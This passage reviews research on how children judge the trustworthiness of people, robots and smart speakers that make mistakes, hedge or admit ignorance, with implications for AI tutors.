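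The tests also required different judgments. To side with the better witness, a child had to choose someone who had hesitated over someone who had been certain, when both had been equally wrong. This requires understanding that hesitation can be justified, and Birch and her colleagues found no evidence of that understanding even in 8-year-olds. In the test with the boxes, both women were confident, and a child only had to avoid the one who had no grounds for her confidence. The same 6-year-old could therefore pass the test with the boxes and fail the one with the witnesses.

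*Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations* describes experiments with a music machine in which an adult told 4-year-olds which block was better. She told some children that she knew and others that she was only guessing, and she turned out to be wrong. When she later said that she knew which of two new blocks worked, the children did not reliably trust her less if she had first claimed to know than if she had guessed. Gelpí and colleagues ran similar experiments with 296 adults and 118 three-year-olds. When the evidence left no doubt that the woman had been wrong, adults trusted her new claim less if she had originally said that she knew. Three-year-olds followed her new advice about 80% of the time, with no clear difference between those she had told she knew and those she had told she was guessing.

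Gelpí and colleagues describe the adults' reasoning with a mathematical model. The learner estimates how much an informant knows and whether she has self-knowledge, the ability to tell what she knows from what she doesn't. An informant with self-knowledge says "I know" when she knows and "I'm guessing" when she doesn't, apart from rare slips, whereas an informant without it says one or the other at random. The learner therefore treats a wrong answer as evidence of self-knowledge if the informant said she was guessing, and as evidence against it if she said she knew.

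With the values that best fitted the adults' choices, the model's learner starts out 80% confident that an informant has self-knowledge. After one false claim, this confidence falls to about 67% if the informant had said she knew, and rises to about 86% if she had said she was guessing. A simpler version, in which the learner takes every "I know" at face value, better fitted the choices of 3- and 4-year-olds. For the 4-year-olds, however, the data favoured it by a factor of only about three, so some of them may already have been making the adult inference.

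These results also suggest that 4-year-olds may have kept learning from the adult who didn't know the word for a ball because she had said nothing false, rather than because they admired her honesty. The adult who guessed wrongly about the blocks had said something false, and children seem to have given her little credit for warning them that it was a guess.

### Questions that nobody can answer

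A speaker's ignorance can even be a sign of expertise. Someone who knows a lot about trees also knows that nobody can say exactly how many leaves they have. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, tested whether children recognize this virtuous ignorance. A little over 100 children, mostly aged 5 to 10, and 53 adults played a detective game in which they had to work out which of two supposed experts was better. Eight of the 16 questions were about exact numbers a person could know, such as the number of keys on a piano, and the other eight were about exact numbers nobody could know, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park.

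For every question, one expert gave an exact number and the other said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." When the question had an answer, participants of all ages usually chose the expert who gave it. For questions that had no answer, the table shows how often they chose the expert who admitted ignorance.

| Group | Average age | Chose the expert who said "I don't know" |
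|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5½ | 28% |
| First grade | 6½ | 27% |
| Second and third grade | 8 | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grade | 10½ | 74% |
| Adults | 39 | 90% |

The 47% among second and third graders probably reflects a mix of children who had grasped the idea of virtuous ignorance and children who hadn't, rather than guessing. If every child had guessed on all eight questions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The actual figure was 43, so many of these children must have chosen the same kind of expert nearly every time.

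Younger children might not realize that nobody can count all the leaves. To check, Kominsky and colleagues asked 55 other children aged 5 to 8 how hard it would be to find out the answers to similar questions, and then had them choose between experts. On a scale from 1 for easy to 900 for hard, 5- and 6-year-olds rated the impossible questions 557 on average and the answerable ones 371. Seven- and 8-year-olds rated them 648 and 343. Both groups could tell the questions apart, yet the younger children chose the expert who admitted ignorance only 24% of the time, and the older children only 43%.

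Kominsky and his colleagues suggest that young children know the impossible questions are hard but can't yet use that knowledge to resist a confident answer. A rating of 557 is only a little past the middle of the scale, so a 5-year-old might also believe that a good enough expert could count the leaves. But if that fully explained the children's mistakes, participants who rated the impossible questions as harder should have been better at choosing between the experts, and they were not once the researchers accounted for age.

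The task may have added to the problem by asking children to name the "better expert", since a young child could reasonably expect an expert to have answers. The preference for informative speakers in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* fits this explanation.

*The better part of not knowing* (2016), the journal version of the study, added questions about the future. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues, who later repeated the task with smart speakers, report that children again began to recognize virtuous ignorance only at around 9. But a child of that age who chooses the expert who admits ignorance does not necessarily value the admission. Birch and colleagues point out that she might only be rejecting someone who makes an implausible claim, such as having counted every leaf.

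Other work has found a preference for modesty in somewhat younger children. Gelpí and colleagues cite studies in which children aged 7 and older considered intellectually humble people nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from than overconfident people. However, these children could have been reacting mainly to the overconfident people's arrogance. Children usually hear an AI tutor say "I don't know" without a boastful speaker to compare it to, so an experiment with an obvious boaster may overstate how much credit they would give the tutor.

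Kominsky and his colleagues also note that their expert explained that nobody could know the answer. They do not expect a bare "I don't know" to make the same impression, since people who know nothing about trees say it too.

### When "sometimes" helps

In one experiment, a speaker's uncertainty helped children learn. McLoughlin and colleagues showed 4- and 5-year-olds a machine that lit up and played music when an adult put certain blocks on it. Each block had two coloured pieces attached. Blocks with a black piece always worked, those with a red piece worked two times out of three, those with a white piece worked one time out of three, and those with a yellow piece never worked. Before the demonstration, another adult told the children what to expect.

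Five-year-olds judged the colours more accurately after the speaker said she knew the black ones worked and the yellow ones didn't than after she said "maybe" and added that she wasn't really sure. Her confident claim matched what the children were about to see.

When the speaker talked about red and white, only her certain statement failed to match the demonstration. Kushnir and colleagues, who include one of the researchers, say that children who heard her state flatly that red worked and white didn't had trouble later distinguishing these colours from the ones that always or never worked. Children who heard "Maybe the red ones sometimes make it go" did not have this trouble.

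The word "sometimes" was essential, because when McLoughlin and colleagues had the adult say only that maybe the red ones worked, it did not help even the 5-year-olds. "Sometimes" describes what red blocks do, which a child can compare with what she sees, whereas a plain "maybe" means that the speaker could be wrong about them. Most chatbot hedges are of the less helpful kind, because "I'm not sure, but..." expresses the speaker's doubt without explaining why the matter is uncertain.

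Somewhat older children may be able to respond to a speaker's degree of doubt. PsyPost's *Children begin weighing confidence in others opinions by age 8 study suggests* describes a study in which children could combine conflicting opinions, such as by choosing 6 dots as a compromise between 4 and 8. By about age 8, they took other people's confidence into account when doing so. The researcher, Baer, notes that many real disagreements have no such obvious middle ground, and that children would also need to discount the confidence of people who are often overconfident.

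### Predictions for a machine that admits doubt

The speakers in all of these experiments were people, so the results can only suggest how children would respond to a machine. If children treat an AI tutor as they treat a human speaker, those under 5 should learn less from its hedged answers than from its confident ones, whether or not the answers are right. They should also turn to a more confident source if one is available. An "I don't know" should reduce children's trust in the tutor less than a wrong answer, and make them wary mainly of its answers to similar questions. If the tutor hedges and then turns out to be wrong, the hedge probably won't do much to preserve their trust.

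Between 5 and 8, children should grow suspicious of a tutor that is often confidently wrong, provided they can find out that it was wrong, but they should give a tutor little credit for hedging at the right moments. If one tutor hedged its answer that Saturn has 146 moons and another flatly stated a different number, a 7-year-old would probably take the flat answer. Children of this age would also tend to be more impressed by a tutor that invented an exact number of leaves than by one that admitted nobody could know. From about 9 or 10, children should prefer the tutor that admits this, especially if it explains why the question has no exact answer. Younger children might also do better with a reason, such as "Astronomers keep finding new moons, so the number changes", than with a bare hedge, because the reason gives information about Saturn, as "sometimes" gave information about the red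 blocks.

These ages could be too optimistic for chatbots. In the experiments with boxes, children could see whether a woman had looked inside and so had grounds for her confidence, but they can't check a chatbot's confidence this way. They may also expect more of a machine than of a person, and so might take "I don't know" as a malfunction. No speaker in these experiments gave a general warning before answering, so the results are little help in predicting how children would interpret "I can make mistakes".

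## Laboratory experiments with robots and devices that make mistakes

When a machine calls a ball a shoe, a child has the same evidence as when a woman does, but may interpret it differently. She might expect a computer to be right about everything and stop believing it after one error, or she might dismiss the error as a glitch that doesn't affect its other answers. To find out how children respond, psychologists have repeated the naming experiments with robots, computers and voice assistants in place of the women in the films.

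Nearly all of these machines followed a script. An assistant in the room controlled some of the robots, while others appeared only on video or as a photograph with a synthetic voice. Most of the designs predate generative AI, and even in recent studies, researchers chose the answers in advance. The mistakes are also cruder than a chatbot's. The robot typically gets every familiar object right or every one wrong, whereas a chatbot is often right and its errors can sound plausible.

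### Choosing between two machines

Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What? That's Not a Chair!*, describe two early experiments. Danovitch and Alzahabi (2013) showed children aged 3 to 5 two computers, one that gave correct information about familiar objects and one that gave incorrect information. The children then relied on the accurate computer to learn about something new. Breazeal and colleagues (2016) found that children believed a robot that gave timely information more than one that did not. Timeliness is not evidence of accuracy, so children seem to judge robots partly by their social behaviour, as they do people.

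Geiskkovitch and her colleagues then directly tested how a robot's errors affect children's trust. At a daycare centre in Winnipeg, 17 children, nearly all aged 3 or 4, sat across a table from two identical Nao robots. One robot correctly named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate, and the other got all four wrong. Each robot then used the same made-up word, such as "ferber", for a different object, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. The children handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time.

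The children in Winnipeg had more trouble when both robots called their objects a "gilly" and the experimenter asked for the "cheena". They showed no reliable preference for either object, perhaps because they were too young for the task. The 5-year-olds in Schmid and colleagues' study had passed a similar test with human speakers by choosing the inaccurate woman's object.

The robots also disagreed about where to put a basket of toys at clean-up time. On the second of two occasions, 13 of the 17 children chose the spot suggested by the robot that had been wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20, and Geiskkovitch and colleagues do not treat it as a real preference. So the experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that preschoolers can hold a robot's errors against it when the question is simple.

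Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, reached the same conclusion with a larger group. They had 102 three-year-olds learn the names of new objects from a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines, and the children believed an accurate robot more than an inaccurate one. According to a British Psychological Society summary of their 2020 paper, they also asked the children about the robots' psychological agency, such as whether a robot could think for itself and choose to move, and about experiences such as feeling pain or being scared. Children who more strongly believed that the robots could think and make decisions were more likely to favour the accurate one. In BOLD's *The social robot teacher*, Brink calls this belief the biggest influence on children's willingness to trust the accurate robot.

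The finding is about how selectively children trust robots, and does not mean that they believe anything a clever-seeming robot tells them. A child who thinks robots can know things has a reason to care when a robot misnames a ball. But Brink and Wellman measured the children's views without changing them, so a third factor, such as a better grasp of the questions, could explain both the views and the choices.

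### One robot or one person

Testing whether children are harder on a machine than on a person requires an experiment with both. In Li and Yow (2024), *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more…*, 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 each watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. The same informant then offered names for new objects. Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans* reports that the robot was a Nao and that the researchers divided the children by age at about 4 years and 7 months.

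Children in both age groups trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. The older children also treated an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate adult alike, but the younger ones trusted the inaccurate robot less.

The younger group showed the same pattern as the 180 Chinese preschoolers in *Living in a digital ecology*, who were just over 4 years old on average and forgave errors by people but not by machines. Children in that study responded to the voice assistant as they did to the robot, so the robot's odd looks are unlikely to explain why they didn't forgive its errors.

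In these two studies, younger preschoolers' treatment of the machines was closer to calibrated trust than to prejudice. Children have little reason to believe a robot's names for unfamiliar objects when it has misnamed familiar ones. Their mistake was to trust the person too much, perhaps because adults have been telling them true things for years.

### A robot against a person

*People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) showed Canadian 3- and 5-year-olds a Nao robot that named familiar objects correctly and a woman who named them incorrectly. Five-year-olds preferred to learn new words from the robot, while 3-year-olds learned equally from both. The results were the same when the researchers replaced Nao with Cozmo, a small robot that does not look like a person. The children also said whether something biological or mechanical belonged inside each robot. Three-year-olds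 chose both about equally, but 5-year-olds chose the mechanical parts, so the older children preferred to learn from the robot even though they understood that it was a machine.

The 3-year-olds' indecision makes sense if children that age forgive people's errors, because an accurate robot then has little advantage over an inaccurate person. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found a similar change with age when the informants did not speak. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with accurate robots even when they showed minimal agency.

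Most of these experiments concern only the names of things. Mao's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, extended the method to school subjects with 107 Chinese children aged 4½ to 6½. For 51 of them, a Nao robot was always right about familiar matters and a woman was always wrong. For the other 56, the roles were reversed. In life science, for example, one informant said that turtles have a shell on their back and the other said that they have wings. The two then disagreed about something the child could not know, such as whether a strange animal lived in trees or in the ground. The table shows how often children asked and believed the informant that had been right.

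| Subject | Asked the accurate robot | Believed the accurate robot | Asked the accurate woman | Believed the accurate woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of objects | 72% | 87% | 64% | 77% |
| Physical science | 63% | 75% | 49% | 64% |
| Life science | 75% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 73% | 40% | 72% |

Children believed the accurate informant in every subject, whether it was the robot or the woman. They were less consistent in choosing whom to ask. When the robot had been wrong about physical science, children still asked it about half the time, but then mostly believed the woman. The figures for mathematics suggest that they asked the inaccurate robot more often than the accurate woman, although the text of the thesis describes a preference for asking the woman. Either way, the difference between whom children asked and whom they believed fits Tong, Wang and Danovitch's suggestion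 that children can have different motives for asking and believing.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, included a comparison that the others lacked. Their 111 children, aged 3 to 6, watched videos of a human and a robot. Children favoured the accurate one when only one was accurate, but leaned towards the robot when both had named every familiar object correctly. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, adds that the preference for the robot was stronger among younger children, while older ones increasingly preferred the human.

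The children also tended to prefer the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret. Stower and colleagues conclude that children's view of a robot's reliability is separate from their wish to spend time with it. When asked who had done things on purpose, children picked the unreliable human but not the unreliable robot, which suggests that they saw the robot's errors as accidents.

### Why the results differ

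Age explains much of the disagreement. Between about 3 and 4½, children seem to give people extra trust that they don't give machines, and by 5 they mostly go by the informant's past accuracy. *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, which examined whom children consult by default, also found a shift from 4-year-olds preferring a human to 5-year-olds increasingly preferring a device.

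Stower and her colleagues found the opposite trend, but their design differed in ways that could matter. When both informants have perfect records, children cannot use accuracy to choose between them, so the result reflects preference more than tracking of accuracy. The children also took part at home, where parents guided them through an online survey. Dolan notes that the novelty of a robot might have attracted them. Li and Yow measured how much children believed a robot or a person alone, which novelty would affect less than a choice between the two.

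Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You*, tested a wider age range in person. Ninety-four Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 played a guessing game with a human on one day and a Nao robot on another. A game-master hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed first, and then the child guessed. The partner guessed right until the child had agreed with it three times in a row, then wrong until the child had disagreed three times in a row, and then right again. Each stage ended after ten rounds if the child had not reached that point.

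Overall, children were as quick to trust the robot as the human. After either partner misled them, they were slower to trust it again than they had been at first. After the researchers adjusted for how well children understood that someone can hold a mistaken belief, 3-year-olds leaned towards the human and 7-year-olds towards the robot, each by a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 8. The 3-year-olds' preference agrees with the studies of younger preschoolers. But the difference appeared only after this adjustment, and the game did not really test belief in an informant. The partner had not seen where the doll was, so a child who followed it was relying on its luck in guessing. Di Dio and colleagues suggest that this is why children who understood mistaken beliefs tended to follow the partner less.

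The studies largely agree that, from age 3, children can believe an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one if they already know the answers that reveal the errors. The results differ mainly in how children treat the person alongside the machine.

### A partner that stops being right

An AI tutor usually gives some right answers before it makes a mistake. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) studied how children respond when a helpful partner starts making mistakes, and whether what the partner says about those mistakes affects their response.

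The researchers recruited 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults. Each child joined a video call and played a word game with a partner, either a young woman called Anne or a Nao robot. The researchers matched the two partners' words and movements as closely as they could. The partner appeared in recorded clips, but the children weren't told this. In each of eight rounds, the screen showed a strange object and three possible names. The partner gave its opinion ("I think it is a lorp"), and the child picked a name. A bell or buzzer immediately signaled whether the child was right.

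The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, it reacted in one of three ways, depending on the child's group:

- A mistaken partner shook its head and said, "oops I made a mistake."
- An apologetic partner did the same and added, "I am so sorry."
- An uncooperative partner pointed and said, "haha I told you the wrong one."

With two kinds of partner and three reactions, there were six groups of 28 children and six groups of 28 adults. The table shows how often players chose the name the partner gave the object. Ranges run from the lowest group to the highest. A player guessing at random would choose that name 33% of the time.

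| When the player chose | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 61% with Anne, 62% with Nao | 82% with Anne, 80% with Nao |
| After one wrong answer | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two wrong answers | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three wrong answers | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children believed an unfamiliar robot or woman before they knew anything about the partner's accuracy. Their trust grew after the partner had been right twice. It persisted after one mistake but fell sharply after a second. The results were similar for the robot and the woman.

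The 6- and 7-year-olds trusted the partner less than the 4- and 5-year-olds did throughout, even while the partner was still right. They also lost more trust than adults did once the errors began. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started formal schooling take a word game more seriously as a test of what they know, while adults have learned that people and devices are rarely wrong all the time.

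It is hard to say which group was better calibrated. Before the final round, the partner had been right in four of seven rounds (57%). Someone who averaged the whole record should still have followed the partner, because guessing among three names succeeds only a third of the time. But someone who concluded from the three errors in a row that something had changed should have stopped. The children's approach works better when a device has broken, while the adults' approach works better when errors are scattered at random. A chatbot's errors can be scattered, or they can cluster in one subject, for example when it is reliable on spelling but keeps getting astronomy wrong.

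After two wrong answers, children were less likely to follow an uncooperative partner, which had boasted of misleading them, than one that had admitted a mistake, with or without an apology. Only 2 of the 28 children playing with the uncooperative woman still followed her at that point. Adults also recognized the bad intention when asked about it, but they followed the uncooperative partner about as often as the others.

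### What the apology changed

The apology made little difference to most children. Across all ages, Flanagan and her colleagues found that the partner's reaction had no reliable overall effect on trust after the errors began. The younger children seemed to respond similarly whether a robot or a woman apologized.

The 6- and 7-year-olds were the exception. When the robot only admitted its mistake, they trusted it less than younger children did, but this age difference did not appear when the robot also apologized. They were also more likely to follow an apologetic robot than an apologetic woman. Their odds of following the robot were about 3.3 times as high, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 10 times. The range is wide because only about half of the 28 children in each group were 6 or 7. Flanagan and her colleagues had planned a different main analysis before collecting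 the data, and they describe the one that produced this result as exploratory.

The researchers suggest that older children see a person's apology as good manners but don't expect one from a machine, so the robot's apology seems sincere. Some children may even take it as a promise to do better. The researchers did not ask the children what they thought the apology meant, so this remains a guess.

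If some children did hear the apology as a promise, the robot broke it every time by being wrong again. Children who kept following it got more answers wrong. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that such signals could stop learners from giving up on a technology that makes occasional mistakes. That could be useful for a tutor that is usually right, but in this game the apology prolonged trust in a robot that had stopped being reliable, which is closer to overtrust.

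An apology also comes later than a hedge. When an AI tutor says "I'm not sure" before it gives the number of Saturn's moons, the child can doubt that number. In this game, the partner said "Oops I made a mistake" after the buzzer had already revealed the error. The child could learn something about the partner's intentions from the apology, but it could not help her judge whether the next answer would be right. The partner began every answer with "I think", including the correct ones, so the experiment cannot show whether children noticed the phrase.

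The game lasted about ten minutes, and an adult or a computer marked every answer. A child using a chatbot at home may encounter its errors over many weeks and never find out about most of them. Nearly all the children came from well-educated families used to video calls, so other children might react differently.

### Whether a machine seems to have a mind

Brink and Wellman's finding that perceived agency is associated with selective trust has not held up consistently. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, children's beliefs about whether the robot could think for itself and tell good from bad did not predict how much they trusted it overall. Children trusted the robot more if they believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions. Adults who believed the robot could think or was like a person trusted it less. *Living in a digital ecology* found that beliefs about agency helped explain how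 much preschoolers trusted voice assistants and humans, but did not report the same for robots.

Mao tested how well children could reason about minds. In one task, a robot wrongly believed that its book was in a drawer, and the child had to say where it would look. Children who did better on tasks like this, whether about robots or people, were less likely to trust the robot when it was the accurate informant. Mao interprets this as caution, but the robot had been right about everything the children could check, so their caution was undertrust.

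These results need not contradict one another, because the studies measured different things: whether children believe a robot can think, whether they can work out what it would mistakenly think, and whether they believe it knows the answers. All of the studies also rely on differences that already existed between children.

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi tested whether beliefs about a robot's mind affect trust by changing those beliefs in three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9. They described one robot as having a mind that understands things, another as having a heart that feels emotions, and a third as having a body that feels hunger and pain. For comparison, they described a fourth robot as unable to do any of these things.

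In the follow-up study, which made clear what each robot lacked, 96 children rated the four robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The table gives the average ratings.

| Robot described as having | How smart | How much they wanted to learn from it | How nice | How much they wanted it as a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mind | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| A heart | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| A body | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
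| None of these | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Children thought the robot with a mind was the smartest and the one with a heart the nicest, and they were equally keen to befriend both. They also thought a robot with only a body, which could feel hunger, was smarter than one with none of these capacities, even though feeling hunger doesn't help with facts. This effect shrank with age, and by 9½ children no longer reliably rated the robots with only a heart or a body as smarter than the robot with none of these capacities.

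A separate study tested whether these descriptions affect belief. Forty-eight children heard two robots give different names to a strange object, such as "modi" and "toma", and chose which name was right. From about age 7½, children believed the robot with a mind over the robot with a heart more often than chance, at an estimated rate of at least 63%. Younger children had no clear preference. Another 48 children chose which robot's example to follow when sharing stickers, toys and cookies with children who had none. They favoured neither the mind nor the heart at any age. Across both groups combined, children began to favour a robot with a mind over one with a body at around 8½.

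So an adult's description of a robot's abilities can change whom a child believes, but the effect is moderate and appears fairly late. The children who made these choices had heard the original descriptions, which did not state what each robot lacked, and nobody checked whether the children understood them. Some may have assumed that the robot with a heart could also think, which would have weakened the effect. The robot with none of the capacities was not included in the word task, so its low ratings do not show that children would reject its answers.

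None of the robots in the word task had a record of being right or wrong, so the children could judge them only by their descriptions. The result therefore doesn't show what a child would do if a robot described as understanding things kept making mistakes while one described as understanding nothing kept being right. In Goldman and colleagues' experiments, 5-year-olds believed accurate robots with minimal agency, which suggests that a robot's record would matter more than its description if the child could see that record.

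## Children's judgements of devices that say they do not know

The robots and computers in the naming experiments always gave an answer, right or wrong. Voice assistants often reply "I don't know" or "Sorry, I don't understand" instead. A child who thinks devices know everything may see this reply as a fault, while a child who already believes there are things devices can't know may find it reasonable.

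### What children expect a device to know

In their first years at school, children come to prefer devices to people as sources of facts. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, had 80 children aged 4 to 5 or 7 to 8 listen to a voice assistant and a person answer questions. The older children trusted the assistant more for facts than the younger ones did. They also trusted the person more for personal information about the experimenter, who was that person's friend. Another 80 children chose which of the two to ask, and their choices changed with age in the same way. These choices were unrelated to how capable of knowing things the children thought each informant was, or whether they had a voice assistant at home.

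Writing for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Girouard and Gelman report that by age 7 the preference for technology covers science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. This preference may weaken as children get older. In the podcast Parenting Understood (2025), Girouard (then publishing as Girouard-Hallam) described trust in technology as an upside-down U, in which young children are sceptical, trust peaks between about 7 and 10, and older children become more discerning.

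Accounts of one much-cited 2019 study conflict. Wang, Tong and Danovitch asked Chinese children aged 5 to 8 whether they believed the internet or a person when the two gave different answers, for example about whether Mars takes 600 or 700 days to go round the sun. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, which quotes Danovitch, reports that the children overwhelmingly sided with a teacher over the internet, and even preferred other children to it. But *Can we Google That?* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2024) cites the same study as evidence that children prefer the internet to peers or teachers by age 7. Danovitch co-wrote both the study and the 2024 paper, so that paper's description probably deserves more weight than the magazine's, but the study is a poor basis for a firm claim either way.

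A separate group in Buenos Aires also found that children turn to technology first. In *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026) asked fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", which almost none of them had heard of. In 74% of replies, the children chose what the researchers call a platform, usually a digital source such as Google and occasionally a book.

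Yet children who chose a person rated their trust in that person's answers at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for those who chose a platform. They also expected to enjoy learning more. Each child rated only the source she had chosen, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of children. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that platforms may still have been more popular because they are faster, since the children had to imagine learning the topic within three hours. A child may therefore ask Google first without trusting it more than she trusts her teacher.

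Preferences also depend on the subject. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research project at the University of Michigan, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a doctor over an AI chatbot 98% of the time and over a grown-up 96% of the time, but they chose a grown-up over the chatbot only 60% of the time. The doctor's advantage therefore seems to have come more from expertise than from being human.

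When they explained their choice between the grown-up and the chatbot, 38% of the children mentioned how credible the source was and 29% mentioned their beliefs about technology. Another 19% mentioned their relationship with a person or how comfortable they would feel, so some were expressing interpersonal trust. None of the children heard any answers, so the study shows which source they would go to first but not whether they would believe what it told them.

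*Can we Google That?* comes closer to testing what children think a device can know. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch told 205 children aged 4 to 12 about people who had asked Alexa, Google or the internet questions, and about the answers they received. In one case, a webpage named the film that would win a big award in ten years. The children then judged whether the source "could answer questions like this in real life".

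As children got older, they became more likely to accept that the devices could answer questions about celebrities and the near future, such as Sunday's weather. They became less likely to accept answers about the distant future or about ordinary people, such as the date of a friend's birthday. Children under 6 were generally divided but sure of their opinions. The youngest children hardly distinguished between what a device could plausibly know and what it could not, although they did not treat the devices as all-knowing. This makes it hard for them to judge whether "I don't know" is a good reply.

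### Smart speakers that admit ignorance

In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam and colleagues tested this judgement directly by adapting Kominsky and colleagues' game with two experts. They recruited 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents in 2023 and 2024. An experimenter explained that a smart speaker searches the internet for an answer and says it out loud. Each participant saw 12 pairs of speakers on a screen, with a different pair for each question.

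In each pair, one smart speaker gave an exact answer and the other always said, "I do not know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." An automated female voice spoke the replies, and the words appeared in a speech bubble. The participant then picked "the better smart speaker". The table shows the four types of question and what the children chose.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Example | Exact answer | When children chose "I do not know" |
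|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible count | 4 | Leaves on all the trees in the world | 809,343,573,353,235 | Consistently from about age 10 |
| Future | 4 | Most popular boys' name in three years | "Definitely" Blaise | Mostly, from about age 8 |
| Answerable count | 2 | Keys on a piano | 88 | Less than 25% of the time |
| Present | 2 | Most popular household pet this year | "Definitely" a dog | Less than 25% of the time |

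Younger children usually preferred exact answers, even to the impossible questions. Older children increasingly chose the speaker that admitted ignorance, but only when the question had no available answer. They were also slightly more willing to accept ignorance about the most popular pet than about the number of piano keys, which makes sense because a pet's popularity can change.

The parents accepted ignorance about the future and ignorance about impossible counts to a similar degree, but children in every age group, including the 11- and 12-year-olds, accepted them to different degrees. The sample had only about 15 children for each year of age, so the turning points at ages 8 and 10 are approximate.

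A 7-year-old may therefore be more impressed by a device that gives an invented number than by one that says it does not know, as with human experts. Children of that age are also near the peak of trust in technology that Girouard-Hallam described, so they may expect the most from devices at an age when they give little credit for an honest admission.

### Why a device's impossible count is convincing

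Girouard-Hallam and colleagues compare these ages with results for human experts, where children began to accept ignorance at around 9 for both kinds of unanswerable question. With smart speakers, children accepted it about a year earlier for questions about the future and about a year later for impossible counts. These differences are small, and different researchers tested separate groups of children years apart, so the differences could be due to chance. Only a study in which the same children judge both people and devices could show whether they are real.

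If the differences are real, they may arise because, as Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest, children expect a device to be as limited as a person in foreseeing the future but to calculate like a computer. A child who thinks this way could reject the forecast about boys' names and still believe the leaf count. *Can we Google That?* partly supports this explanation, since the older children in that study doubted that devices could answer questions about the distant future. *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025), in which 164 children aged 7 to 10 compared Google with a person, also partly supports it. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite that study as showing that children see limits to how well technology can predict.

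But *Can we Google That?* also describes earlier research in which children aged 7 to 10 thought Google could answer questions about the future better than a person could. Children who believed this should have been slower to accept ignorance about the future from a smart speaker than from a human expert, yet they seem to have been quicker. The explanation works better for the impossible counts.

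Girouard-Hallam and colleagues acknowledge that children under 10 may also find enormous numbers harder to think about than the future. That could explain why the same children accepted the two kinds of ignorance at different ages. It does not explain why children judging human experts seemed to accept both at about the same age, unless the questions in the two studies differed in difficulty.

Girouard-Hallam and colleagues also consider whether young children might decide at once that any answer is better than none, while older ones stop to ask whether the answer is possible. The study cannot confirm this because it did not measure how quickly children decided or give them a second task at the same time. Also, if children had a general preference for getting an answer, they should have found the questions about the future as hard as the impossible counts, but they found them easier.

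Young children's bias towards believing what they are told could also explain why they choose the exact answer, but only if the bias is stronger for numbers than for statements about what is possible. The speaker that admitted ignorance also claimed that nobody could answer the question precisely, so a child who simply believed what she heard would have to believe two contradictory statements.

The smart speaker study did not check whether the children thought a smart speaker could count the leaves. Kominsky and colleagues had asked children how difficult such questions were, and even young children rated the impossible ones as harder. A 7-year-old who chose the exact answer might have mistakenly believed that a computer can count every leaf. Or she might have known that it could not and still thought that a good speaker should give a number. A lesson about how smart speakers find information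 could correct the first mistake but would do less about the second.

Children who were familiar with smart speakers were more likely to favour exact answers to unanswerable questions, especially at older ages. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that these children may have used the devices as calculators or homework aids and come to expect an answer to everything.

This result is shaky, however. The published estimates for the effect of familiarity fall outside their confidence intervals, which suggests a statistical or printing error. Families also chose whether to use smart speakers, so children who already thought highly of the devices may have used them more. In the 2022 study, having a voice assistant at home was unrelated to whom children chose to ask.

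### What choosing the better speaker leaves out

A child's choice of the better speaker does not show what she would believe afterwards. A 6-year-old might pick the speaker that gave an exact number of leaves because she thinks smart speakers are supposed to answer, without believing that there are exactly 809,343,573,353,235 leaves. An 11-year-old might pick the speaker that said it did not know only because that number is absurd, a problem that Birch and colleagues also saw in the version with human experts.

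The children also could not use their opinion of a speaker to judge its next answer, because every question came with a new pair of speakers. The study therefore cannot show whether hearing a device say "I do not know" about leaves would make a child more confident in its answer about Saturn. A child with calibrated trust would make this connection, at least if a device that admits ignorance at the right times is also more accurate when it does answer. Researchers could test for this by keeping the same two speakers throughout and then having them give different answers to a question that is new to the child.

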